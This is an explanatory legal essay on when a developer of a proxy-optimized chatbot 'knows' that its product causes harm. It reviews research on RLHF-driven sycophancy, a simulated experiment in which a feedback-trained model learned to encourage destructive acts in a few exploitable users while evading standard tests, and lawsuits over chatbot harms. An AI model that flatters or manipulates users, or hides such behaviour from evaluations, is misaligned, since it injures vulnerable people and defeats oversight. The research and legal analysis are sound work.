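# When Deploying a Proxy-Optimized AI Model Counts as Knowing Harm Under the Law

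## How does training on a proxy produce a model that harms some users?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. A company that runs a chatbot or a social media feed can't directly measure whether its product does someone good, but it can count thumbs-up ratings, return visits and minutes spent. When it trains, tunes or selects its system to score well on those measures, it produces a proxy-optimized model. Most of the time, what scores well also helps users, since people tend to approve of what helps them. When what scores well differs from what helps, the system may flatter, hook or mislead some of its users.

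The best-studied failure of this kind in chatbots is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interest. Bereaved families and a state attorney general have sued OpenAI over deaths and injuries they attribute to ChatGPT. Many of the legal rules that bear on such cases depend on the defendant's mental state, meaning what it intended, knew or disregarded. Hardly any developer sets out to hurt its users. The harder question is whether a developer that optimizes for a proxy, and has read the research on how that goes wrong, *knows* in the law's sense that its product will hurt someone. The answer depends on legal definitions and on what there is for a developer to know, starting with how companies build chatbots.

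### From comparisons to a reward model

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it on sample conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, until it answers questions instead of continuing them. But almost any question has many passable answers, and the samples don't show which ones people prefer.

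The developer shows people two answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. It uses many thousands of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which can score any answer. The developer usually trains the reward model so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how people will split. Equal scores predict an even split, and a wider gap predicts a more lopsided one. The chatbot then writes answers to practice questions, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's own version in similar terms, with a mix of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

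A reward model trained on human preferences learns from which answers people picked, without information about whether those answers were true or what happened to the people who acted on them. If people sometimes picked well-phrased errors, its scores will sometimes favor such errors.

### Approval and engagement as targets

The feedback used in training can also come from ordinary users instead of paid raters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a reward model on the heart-emoji "Love" reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot leave on about one message in a thousand. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention: a ten-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. The team then trained versions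 of the chatbot that gave this score different weights alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on randomly chosen users. The version with the heaviest weight drew 28% more Love reactions, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Its tone also became bubblier, and when the team pushed the optimization too far, the chatbot began signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Because users seldom send hearts when the chatbot refuses a request, the reward model also gave lower scores to some proper refusals.

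A company can also use approval to choose which model to release, even if it didn't use approval in training. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to separate random groups of users and compares how the groups behave. OpenAI says its A/B tests before a launch measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, among other things. It had also added thumbs data as a reward signal in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days as too sycophantic. Han and colleagues recommend using their Love score to decide whether to release a model, but only together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

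Developers of companion chatbots often say they aim to increase engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reported that a reward model built from user behavior on the Chai platform lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work to make its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more engaging. Trained annotators supplied the main reward, and predictions of whether a user would keep talking or give a thumbs-up helped to select training examples. Seven of the eight deployed models beat the baseline in seven-day A/B tests, with gains of up to 8.8% in the breadth of engagement and 19.4% in its depth. General-purpose assistants have targets too.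 In late 2025, OpenAI aimed to raise its daily active users by five percent by the end of the year, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

None of this is evidence of harm, since a chatbot may hold people's attention because it is good. But a seven-day test that measures engagement cannot detect an injury that takes a month to appear.

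### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a user describes a plan to quit work and put the family savings into a café, and the plan has an obvious flaw. A model could praise the plan or point out the flaw. If a hundred people compared the two answers, 55 might pick the praise and 45 the warning, which most people would call nearly a tie.

A reward model that fits these votes scores the praise higher by the natural logarithm of 55/45, about 0.2. Training then pursues two aims: raise the score, and keep the chatbot close to the way it answered before, so that it doesn't drift into gibberish that happens to score well. A number written β sets the weight of that restraint. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out where training ends up if it runs all the way to its optimum. For two answers, their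 result comes to this:

new odds of praise = old odds of praise × (55/45)^(1/β)

They put common values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. Below are the formula's results for a chatbot that initially praised such plans half the time and for one that initially praised them one time in ten.

| β | Share of praise, starting from 50% | Share of praise, starting from 10% |
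|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

When the vote is more lopsided, the effect is extreme even under the strongest of these restraints. In Slocum and colleagues' example, a model trained on an 80–20 split at β = 0.1 produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

The split disappears because nothing in the training rewards the chatbot for reproducing it. The 45 votes out of 100 for the warning only slightly narrow the gap between the two scores, and praise still scores higher every time. Without any restraint, the optimal chatbot always gives the top-scoring answer, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). The same problem can arise without retraining. If a chatbot that flatters in half its drafts writes four of them and the reward model picks the winner, there is about a 94% chance that at least one draft flatters,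 and a flattering draft wins whenever there is one. So the 45 people who wanted the warning get praise as well, even if one of them is about to sign a lease.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a more general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When optimization is weak, sycophancy grows if the reward model scores agreement with a user's false belief higher, on average, than correction of it. By the same arithmetic, a 55–45 vote for the warning would have nearly eliminated the flattery. The effect also approaches zero when the original chatbot almost always answers the same way, because there is little variety to select from. The formulas describe an ideal end point, whereas real training stops short of it and mixes in other rewards. In the paper's computational experiments, however, gaps in favor of agreement were common, and they shifted behavior in every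 configuration tried. A developer can measure that gap before training starts, and the paper derives a penalty on agreement that would keep sycophancy from rising. A developer can therefore foresee the drift in a particular case and, at least in theory, correct it.

### Evidence from trained models

Early evidence on real preferences came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the human choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points, roughly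 the margin in the café example. In a separate test on popular misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the user's mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. The endorsement usually scored below a correction that included an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored higher almost half the time. Optimizing against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, and some sycophancy was present before this stage of training.

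*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings from users, some of whom reward bad advice. The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and a second language model to play the users. In one setting, users confided an urge to do something destructive, such as taking drugs, and the "gameable" users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them from cues in the conversation and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original. Mixing safety data into the training improved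 scores on such tests but did little to change the behavior.

The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers chose the gameable users' tastes themselves, so it does not show how often this happens in deployed products. But it does show that a model's average scores can reveal no problem while a small group of users suffers all the harm, which matters a good deal for proof of knowledge.

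*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a late-2026 study by a team at Meta, complicates the claim that human raters teach chatbots to flatter. The team counted how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers. In three datasets, they preferred it more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common outcome, and much of the preference was for agreement with users who were right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference varied by group. Voters on the open platform Chatbot Arena favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in a dataset meant to capture diverse values leaned slightly against it.

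In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. On three benchmarks, the models already showed at least 92% of their later sycophancy before any training on preferences. That training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

This is serious evidence against the simple account, so we should check for a 55–45 vote for flattery, as in the café example, rather than assume it. But the evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The three models are small research models with three to eight billion parameters, and none is a commercial product that its maker tunes on live users' ratings. The evidence also doesn't clear developers. Whichever stage produces sycophancy, an A/B test that picks winners by approval can still select for it. Yang and colleagues conclude that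 responsibility moves away from users' tastes and toward developers' choices of training data.

### What a developer might know

"The company knew" can mean at least three things: that it knew proxies in general go wrong, that it knew its own model is sycophantic, or that it knew its own model injures people. A developer can know one of these without knowing the next, and the research supports some of these claims much better than others.

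The claim that training on a proxy can go wrong is about as well supported as any in the field. Proofs show how it can happen, experiments have demonstrated it, and companies have reported it in their own products. Developers can hardly claim not to know this, since staff at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI wrote much of the literature. But this knowledge is general, so it gives developers reason to look for problems without establishing whether a particular model has any.

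Outsiders can test a model for sycophancy as well as its developer can. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of conduct. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. These prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In one case retold by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

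Newer measurements show that a model's behavior depends on what is in its prompt as well as on its training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. They wrote their test questions to provoke sycophancy, so the figure is a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary use. Their automated grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time, so sycophancy can be measured fairly dependably without human graders. The evidence that a model harms some users is therefore strong when someone has tested that model. For an untested model, harm is only likely, and Williams and colleagues' experiment suggests that a good score on a standard test does not fully rule it out.

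The evidence of injury is thinner. The best again comes from Cheng and colleagues, who ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and said they were 13% more likely to return to it, which shows the café problem in real people. These findings are causal and the effects are not trivial, but they are based on self-reports from Americans taken right after one conversation. The comparison chatbot also disapproved of the user's conduct, because the team found that readers often took a neutral answer for approval.

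Longer studies have mixed results. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases its main finding, stated in the title, on an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being through reduced contact with people, but the study is observational, and the indirect associations among continuing users are tiny, at most 0.06 in standardized units. A four-week randomized study by Fang and colleagues, summarized in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), found that the kind of chatbot use it assigned had no significant effect. Heavier voluntary use was associated with more loneliness and dependence,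 but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

Lower well-being, or a harsher view of one's friends, is much less serious than the deaths in the lawsuits. The public evidence for injuries that grave consists mostly of individual cases. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) collects reports of delusions, self-harm, and medical and financial harm. Such reports put a developer on notice that something may be badly wrong, but they don't show how often these harms occur, and they seldom establish whether the chatbot caused them. So the research supports the claim that sycophantic models distort ordinary users' judgment and gives some support to the claim that they cause lasting social harm, but it gives little support to any estimate of how many people a particular model will gravely injure.

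A developer may know more than journals have published, because it has the conversation logs and test results. Georgetown Law therefore lists questions for the companies, including whether they have run A/B tests comparing how sycophantic and non-sycophantic behavior affect retention.

### Civil suits and prosecutions

A developer's knowledge can matter in both civil suits and criminal prosecutions. In a civil suit, an injured person, a family or a government office asks a court for money or for an order to change a practice. The plaintiff usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, and some civil claims require no proof of knowledge. In a criminal prosecution, the government must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, including any mental state the crime requires. A convicted company is generally fined, and a convicted executive can go to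 prison.

The same conduct can lead to both criminal and civil proceedings. *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026) reports that Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and has also filed a civil suit that treats the chatbot as a defective product. The investigation is not a criminal charge, and the state still has to prove the allegations in its civil complaint.

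## How certain of harm must a developer be to "know" of it?

Under American criminal and civil law, a person knows that harm will follow only if they are nearly certain of it. A developer that thinks its chatbot may well injure someone does not "know" of the harm, although it may be reckless. This rule is much harder to apply to a product with hundreds of millions of users than to one act with one victim, because the developer can be nearly certain that someone will be harmed without expecting harm to any particular person.

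### The ladder of mental states

American lawyers often take their definitions from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, completed in 1962. The Code has no legal force. H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, part of an open casebook for law students, explains that the drafters hoped legislatures would replace vague old terms such as "maliciously" with four defined ones. According to England's *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through these provisions. New Jersey's legislature, for example, adopted much of their wording, as Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) shows.

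The provisions are in section 2.02, reprinted in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*. With few exceptions, nobody is guilty of an offense under the Code without one of the four mental states. The discussion below applies these states to a developer whose chatbot encourages some users to stop taking their medication.

| Mental state | What it requires for a result | The developer |
|---|---|---|
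| Purpose | Wanting to cause the result | Wants users to fall ill |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain | Doesn't want anyone to fall ill, but is practically certain that the release will cause it |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Sees a serious risk and releases the chatbot anyway, without a good enough reason |
| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk when one should have | Never thinks of the risk, though a careful developer would have |

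The Code attaches no percentage to "practically certain." For recklessness and negligence, it requires a gross departure from proper conduct, so criminal negligence is worse than the ordinary carelessness that supports a civil suit. According to H2O, a prosecutor who proves a higher mental state has also met any requirement for a lower one. Under the Code, killing someone knowingly is murder, while killing recklessly is usually manslaughter but can be murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life.

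Knowledge and recklessness differ in more than the degree of certainty they require. A risk makes someone reckless only if it is unjustifiable, so a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient is not reckless. The definition of knowledge has no such condition, so someone who knowingly causes a death must rely on a separate defense, such as having prevented a greater evil. If a prosecutor charges a developer with knowing harm instead of reckless harm, the product's benefits no longer affect whether the developer's conduct meets the definition of the crime.

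### Knowing a fact about the model

Under the Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware that it exists, and knows a result if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's draft *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* puts these two definitions in separate clauses.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its chatbot endorses delusions in a fifth of difficult conversations. This knowledge of the model may be enough for an offense that requires no injury, such as lying to a regulator about the test. For a homicide charge that depends on knowledge, the developer would have to be practically certain that someone with delusions will encounter this behavior, that they will act on what the chatbot tells them, and that they will die when they would otherwise have survived. Even if the developer is 90% confident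 of each step, given the ones before, it is only 73% confident of the death.

The Code also has a looser rule for facts, related to willful blindness. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is untrue. The Code has no matching rule for results. A document showing that a company knew its model was sycophantic may therefore prove knowledge of that fact but leave open whether the company knew harm would result.

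### Substantial certainty in civil suits

In a civil suit over an injury, courts usually treat knowledge of a result as a form of intent. The standard definitions are in the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of judge-made law, which courts often follow but don't have to. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a person intends a consequence if they want it or believe it is substantially certain to follow. In one of its examples, a man throws a bomb into an office to kill his enemy, knowing that the enemy's stenographer is there too. He doesn't want to hurt the stenographer, but he is liable for doing so intentionally. As the consequence becomes less certain, the conduct counts as reckless rather than intentional.

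In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a lawn chair, and a woman who was about to sit in it fell and broke her hip. The Washington Supreme Court held that he could be liable for battery without meaning any harm if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. It sent the case back for a finding on what he actually knew, rather than what a more thoughtful child would have realized.

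The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) keeps this test and defines recklessness separately. A person is reckless if they know of a risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to others, and fail to take a precaution whose burden is slight compared with the risk. A developer that knows of a serious danger and refuses an easy fix can therefore be reckless even if harm is far from certain.

German criminal law sets a lower bar for intent than near certainty. A person who recognizes that death is possible and accepts it can have the intent required for murder, while someone who seriously trusts that all will go well is only negligent. In 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this rule in upholding the murder conviction of a driver who had killed a man in an illegal street race in Berlin. German criminal law covers individuals, so the rule could apply to an executive or engineer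 but not to the company.

### When large numbers make harm certain

A tiny risk to each person becomes a near-certainty for someone when enough people face it. If each of N users independently faces an added risk r of a serious injury, the chance that at least one of them suffers it is:

1 − (1 − r)^N

Here is what happens when the risk to each user is one in a million.

| Users | Expected injuries | Chance of at least one |
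|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 800 million | 800 | practically 100% |

With 800 million users, an added risk of about one in 174 million per user makes at least one injury 99% certain, and few products of any kind are that safe. A developer that knew its chatbot posed such a risk would have statistical knowledge, meaning it would be nearly certain that its activity will hurt someone, without knowing whom.

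In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons contrasts a driver who goes through an intersection aware that the car is likely to injure a pedestrian with a builder who proceeds with a large project, confident that some workers will get hurt. Simons calls the driver's knowledge individualized and the builder's statistical. Both the law and ordinary moral judgment treat the driver's conduct as much worse and much harder to justify. Simons thinks this distinction is difficult to explain, since the builder may be more certain of an injury than the driver and may expect more of them. He still defends the view that acting on statistical knowledge is usually, but not always, less culpable than acting on individualized knowledge.

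A comment on the definition of intent in the *Restatement (Third)* limits the substantial-certainty test to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims within a localized area. The owner of a high-rise project, for example, can confidently predict serious injuries to workers without causing them intentionally. The same is true of a railroad that can predict accidents and a knife manufacturer that can predict that some customers will cut themselves.

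Courts have made similar distinctions. In *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1997), a truck driver who developed lung cancer after years of riding with a smoker sued the maker of his colleague's cigarettes for battery. A federal court in Maryland rejected the claim, reasoning that even if the company knew smoke would reach some nonsmokers, such general knowledge was not intent. By contrast, in *Bradley v. American Smelting & Refining Co.* (1985), Washington's Supreme Court found the intent needed for trespass when particles from a copper smelter drifted onto land about four miles away. The company did not want them there, but it knew they had to land somewhere nearby.

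Under these authorities, a chatbot's entire user base is too large and scattered a class for the substantial-certainty test. A claim would stand a better chance if the developer knew that a small group, such as the participants in a pilot program at one clinic, was in acute danger.

The Model Penal Code has no such limit in its text. Read literally, its definition of knowledge covers a builder who is practically certain that the project will kill a worker. But prosecutors don't normally charge builders with murder for such deaths, and the best-known American prosecution over a mass-produced design alleged recklessness, a lower mental state. Indiana tried Ford for reckless homicide in 1980 over three deaths in a Pinto, a small car with an allegedly dangerous fuel system, and the jury acquitted the company.

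### Why the builder is not a knowing killer

A dam might take 5,000 workers several years to build, with a one-in-1,000 chance that any given worker will die on the job. The builder should expect five deaths and can be 99.3% sure of at least one. If this counted as knowing killing, nobody could legally build a large dam, however careful they were.

One explanation is that no single decision makes a death likely. The builder hires a crew or orders a crane, and each choice adds a little risk. A death becomes nearly certain only because these risks add up over thousands of people and several years. But this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a drinks company learns that one of the million bottles in its warehouse contains a lethal poison, and ships them all because destroying them would be expensive. The company doesn't know who will die, and each customer's risk is only one in a million,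 yet most people would say it knowingly killed someone.

The builder differs from the drinks company mainly in having a justification. The dam may provide power and prevent floods, and nobody knows how to build one without risk. If the builder has paid for sensible precautions, the remaining deaths result from building something worth having. The poisoned bottle contributes nothing to the value of the other 999,999, and the company could have avoided the death by throwing the drinks away.

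A chatbot developer can make part of the builder's argument. Its product may help hundreds of millions of people with their work, studies or health, and some tragic conversations will occur under any design. But the product's overall benefits do not justify every feature. If the company could remove a sycophantic tendency and keep nearly everything people value, it needs to justify leaving the tendency in. A removable flaw is in this respect more like the bottle than the dam, provided it does injure people.

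Unlike a builder, who gains nothing from the falls that kill workers, a developer that optimizes for approval may profit from the flattery that misleads its users. Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer a sycophantic chatbot suggests this. The profit doesn't establish purpose, because the developer still doesn't want anyone to be harmed. But it gives the developer a reason to overestimate the drawbacks of a fix, because the safer model may look worse by the developer's own metrics.

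Consent also helps the builder. Adult workers know that construction is dangerous and take the job for pay. Imposing the risk on them is fairer because they have some choice and share in the gains. Their consent is not a complete defense even for the builder, since the Code generally doesn't let people consent to serious injury outside sports and similar shared activities. It also doesn't excuse missing guardrails.

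Users' consent to the risk is weaker with chatbots. Users know that a chatbot can make mistakes, but they may not know that it tends to agree with them, and a person with delusions may be unable to recognize the danger. Some users are children. Relatives who lose someone never agreed to the risk. A warning helps only if it reaches the people at risk in a form they can act on.

The risk may also be less evenly spread than on a construction site, as it was among Williams and colleagues' simulated users. An average risk of one in a million could mean a risk of one in a thousand for some users and almost none for the rest. Harm to any one of the higher-risk users is still far from certain. But if the company can identify them, it can protect them without changing the product for everyone, which makes doing nothing harder to justify.

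### How much should scale count?

Those who would treat a large developer as knowing compare it to a doctor. A doctor who gives one patient an injection that is 99% likely to kill them, for no good reason, knows what will happen. It seems odd to judge a company more leniently when it is 99.9% sure of causing at least one death and expects hundreds, merely because it can't name the victims. The company may also have better data than any doctor.

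However, if certainty about someone, somewhere is enough, whether a company "knows" depends on how big it is. A developer whose chatbot adds a one-in-100-million risk of death for each of its 800 million users can expect eight deaths and be 99.97% sure of at least one. If the developer were split into 80 companies, each offering the same chatbot to 10 million people, the expected total would still be eight deaths, but each company would have only a 9.5% chance of causing any. Users would be no safer and no company would have taken more care, but none would "know" that it was going to cause a death. By the same standard, a hospital would count as knowingly causing death if it performed enough operations.

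This is a good reason not to let scale settle the question by itself, but scale is still relevant. A company with many users can collect evidence that a small one cannot, and it can spread the cost of a precaution over more people. A $1 million safety study costs about an eighth of a cent per user for a company with 800 million users, but a dollar per user for a company with one million. A fix also prevents more injuries when there are more users, while the cost of designing it may hardly increase.

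Suppose a fix costs $100 million, including everything users lose from it, and prevents 20 deaths, or $5 million per death. In 2023, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13 million in its cost-benefit analyses of safety measures. By that standard, the developer should make the fix, but not if it costs $2 billion and prevents the same 20 deaths. The cost of a fix therefore matters a lot in distinguishing a defensible risk from a reckless one, but it does not change how certain the harm is.

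### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimated the percentage of active users who showed signs of each of three problems in a given week, but didn't give the total number of users. Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* used that figure to turn one percentage into a headcount. The same multiplication gives the following numbers for all three problems.

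| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Number, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding these numbers together would double-count people who show signs of more than one problem. Multiplying them by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, since the same person may appear week after week. The 560,000 is OpenAI's estimate of how many people showed possible signs of an emergency, whatever they were using ChatGPT for. Windows Central wrongly described them as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help.

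The figures are also uncertain counts of people in distress. OpenAI explained that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of such conversations. Even a low error rate matters when the condition is rare. If the system wrongly flagged 0.03% of the people without signs of psychosis or mania, it would produce about 240,000 false alarms, or 43% of the 560,000. The system will also miss some people, so the true number could be higher or lower.

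Even a perfect count of ChatGPT users in distress would not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many would have been in distress without it. In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 1.4% of adults reported having made a suicide plan in the past year. This shows that any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in crisis, though a yearly figure from one country can't be compared directly with OpenAI's weekly figure. OpenAI's figures also don't distinguish a person whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a helpline from a person whose despair it made worse. Emotional attachment is more closely tied to the product than distress is, but it is not in itself an injury.

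OpenAI also compared versions of its model, and this evidence is closer to the legal question. It estimated that an updated model gave 65% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about mental health than the August 15 version did, and about 80% fewer in conversations about emotional reliance. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader found that the new model met the standards 92% of the time, against 27% for the old one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built these tests around cases its models were not yet handling well, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The old model's 73% failure rate therefore does not show that it mishandled about 409,000 of the 560,000 users. A poor response also does not necessarily injure the user. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with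 one another only 71–77% of the time.

The post is good evidence that OpenAI knew it had many vulnerable users, and that it could make its model respond better to them. That bears on recklessness and on the cost of a fix, but it is not evidence that OpenAI was practically certain its model had injured anyone.

A week later, Georgetown Law criticized the post for not explaining why OpenAI had chosen these problems and left out others, such as substance abuse, and for not describing its method in detail. OpenAI had not committed to regular updates and had warned that future measurements might not be comparable. Georgetown Law asked how many instances of harm users had reported or the company had documented, and proposed controlled experiments on whether a chatbot's long-term memory worsens sycophancy. Reports of harm would provide cases to investigate, and experiments could help show what the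 product had caused.

### Measuring the added risk

To know how much harm a chatbot causes, a developer needs to know its added risk, which is the injury rate among people who use it minus the rate the same people would have experienced otherwise. "Otherwise" could mean with no chatbot or with a safer version that the developer could have released. The same chatbot can reduce injuries compared with no chatbot and increase them compared with the safer version.

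Suppose that 103 in every million people would suffer a certain injury in a year without a chatbot, 100 would with the chatbot as released, and 98 would with an available safer version. The released chatbot prevents three injuries per million users, so the developer can truthfully say that it makes people safer. But choosing this version over the safer one causes two additional injuries per million, or 1,600 among 800 million users. Comparing the released chatbot with no chatbot shows whether the product does more good than harm overall, but measuring the harm from the developer's choice requires comparing it with the safer version.

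A developer could estimate the second difference by releasing the safer version to a random group of users first and comparing the groups over time. This wouldn't require making anyone's chatbot worse. A large company could easily run such a test for a fairly common outcome. Detecting a 10% rise in the share of users with indicators of suicidal planning, from 0.15% to 0.165%, would take about 1.1 million people in each group, assuming an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and the usual 5% threshold for false alarms.

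Differences in rare injuries are much harder to detect. To tell 100 injuries per million from 98 with the same reliability, the developer would need two groups of about 390 million people, together nearly all of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025. It would also have to learn about injuries that happen after people close the app. So a difference that injures 1,600 people a year could be almost impossible to detect in the whole population. Focusing on vulnerable users would greatly reduce the number of people needed. If all the injuries in this example fell among the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, two groups of about 235,000 would be enough.

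Having more users does not make the developer certain of harm unless it has a measurement or other strong evidence that its product causes harm. The formula for large numbers works only if the developer already knows the risk to each user. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its chatbot adds a one-in-a-million risk of death, and a 40% chance that it adds none. If the risk is real, 10 million users make at least one death almost certain, so the developer can be about 60% sure that the chatbot will kill someone. With 800 million users, it can still be only about 60% sure, because more users don't reduce the doubt about whether the chatbot causes deaths at all.

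For deaths and psychotic breakdowns, that doubt remains considerable on the public evidence. A developer relying only on this evidence could easily know of a serious risk, which is enough for recklessness if the risk is also substantial and unjustifiable, but it could hardly be practically certain that deaths or breakdowns would result. A developer can be more certain of milder effects. Given the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a developer that has found its own model strongly sycophantic can be close to certain that the model will leave some users too sure they are right and less willing to apologize, though courts rarely treat an unjustified sense of being right as an injury.

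## Which legal claims depend on what the developer knew?

Meyer argues that anyone considering criminal charges against AI companies should ask what their executives knew and when, which is the right question for most prosecutions. A family suing for compensation may not need to prove what executives knew, because the usual claims over a dangerous product depend on its design, its warnings or the care its maker took. The table lists the main claims, roughly in order of how much the developer must have known.

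| Claim | What the developer must have known | What proof of knowledge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Nothing, in California | Evidence of the danger and of a possible fix |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | Nothing, if science could have revealed the risk | Covers risks that only the developer had discovered |
| Negligence | Nothing, if a careful developer would have seen the risk | Shows that the harm was foreseeable |
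| FTC civil penalties | That its conduct was unlawful, though circumstances can sometimes imply this | Allows a penalty for each violation |
| Involuntary manslaughter | A grave risk to life, though in some states missing an obvious one is enough | Makes a conviction far more likely |
| Punitive damages in California | That harm was probable | Money on top of compensation |
| Assisting suicide | That it was helping someone to die | Not enough unless the help was deliberate |
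| Aiding another person's wrong | The wrong it was helping | Usually not enough without intent to help |

### Defective design

Under strict liability, a company can owe compensation for an injury even if it took all reasonable care. California has two tests for a defective design, which Justice Joyce Kennard summarized in a separate opinion in *Carlin v. Superior Court (Upjohn Co.)* (California Supreme Court, 1996). A design is defective if the product is less safe than consumers expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. A plaintiff can meet either test without showing what the maker knew. Under the second test, the plaintiff has to show only that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design was worth its risks.

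Evidence of what the developer knew is still useful to a plaintiff who doesn't have to prove a guilty mind. Suppose a developer tested a less sycophantic version of its chatbot, found that it responded better to people with delusions, and dropped it because return visits fell by 1%. Those results are excellent evidence that a safer design was available with only a small loss of return visits. They matter even more in the many states where the plaintiff has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

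Some proposed alternatives are less convincing. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), an article written for plaintiffs' lawyers, points to the therapy chatbot Therabot. In a clinical trial, Therabot users with depression saw their symptoms fall by 51% on average. But its makers built it for therapy and clinicians supervised its use, so the trial doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot could be equally safe and still do everything else its users want. A version of the general-purpose chatbot that flatters users less would be a fairer comparison.

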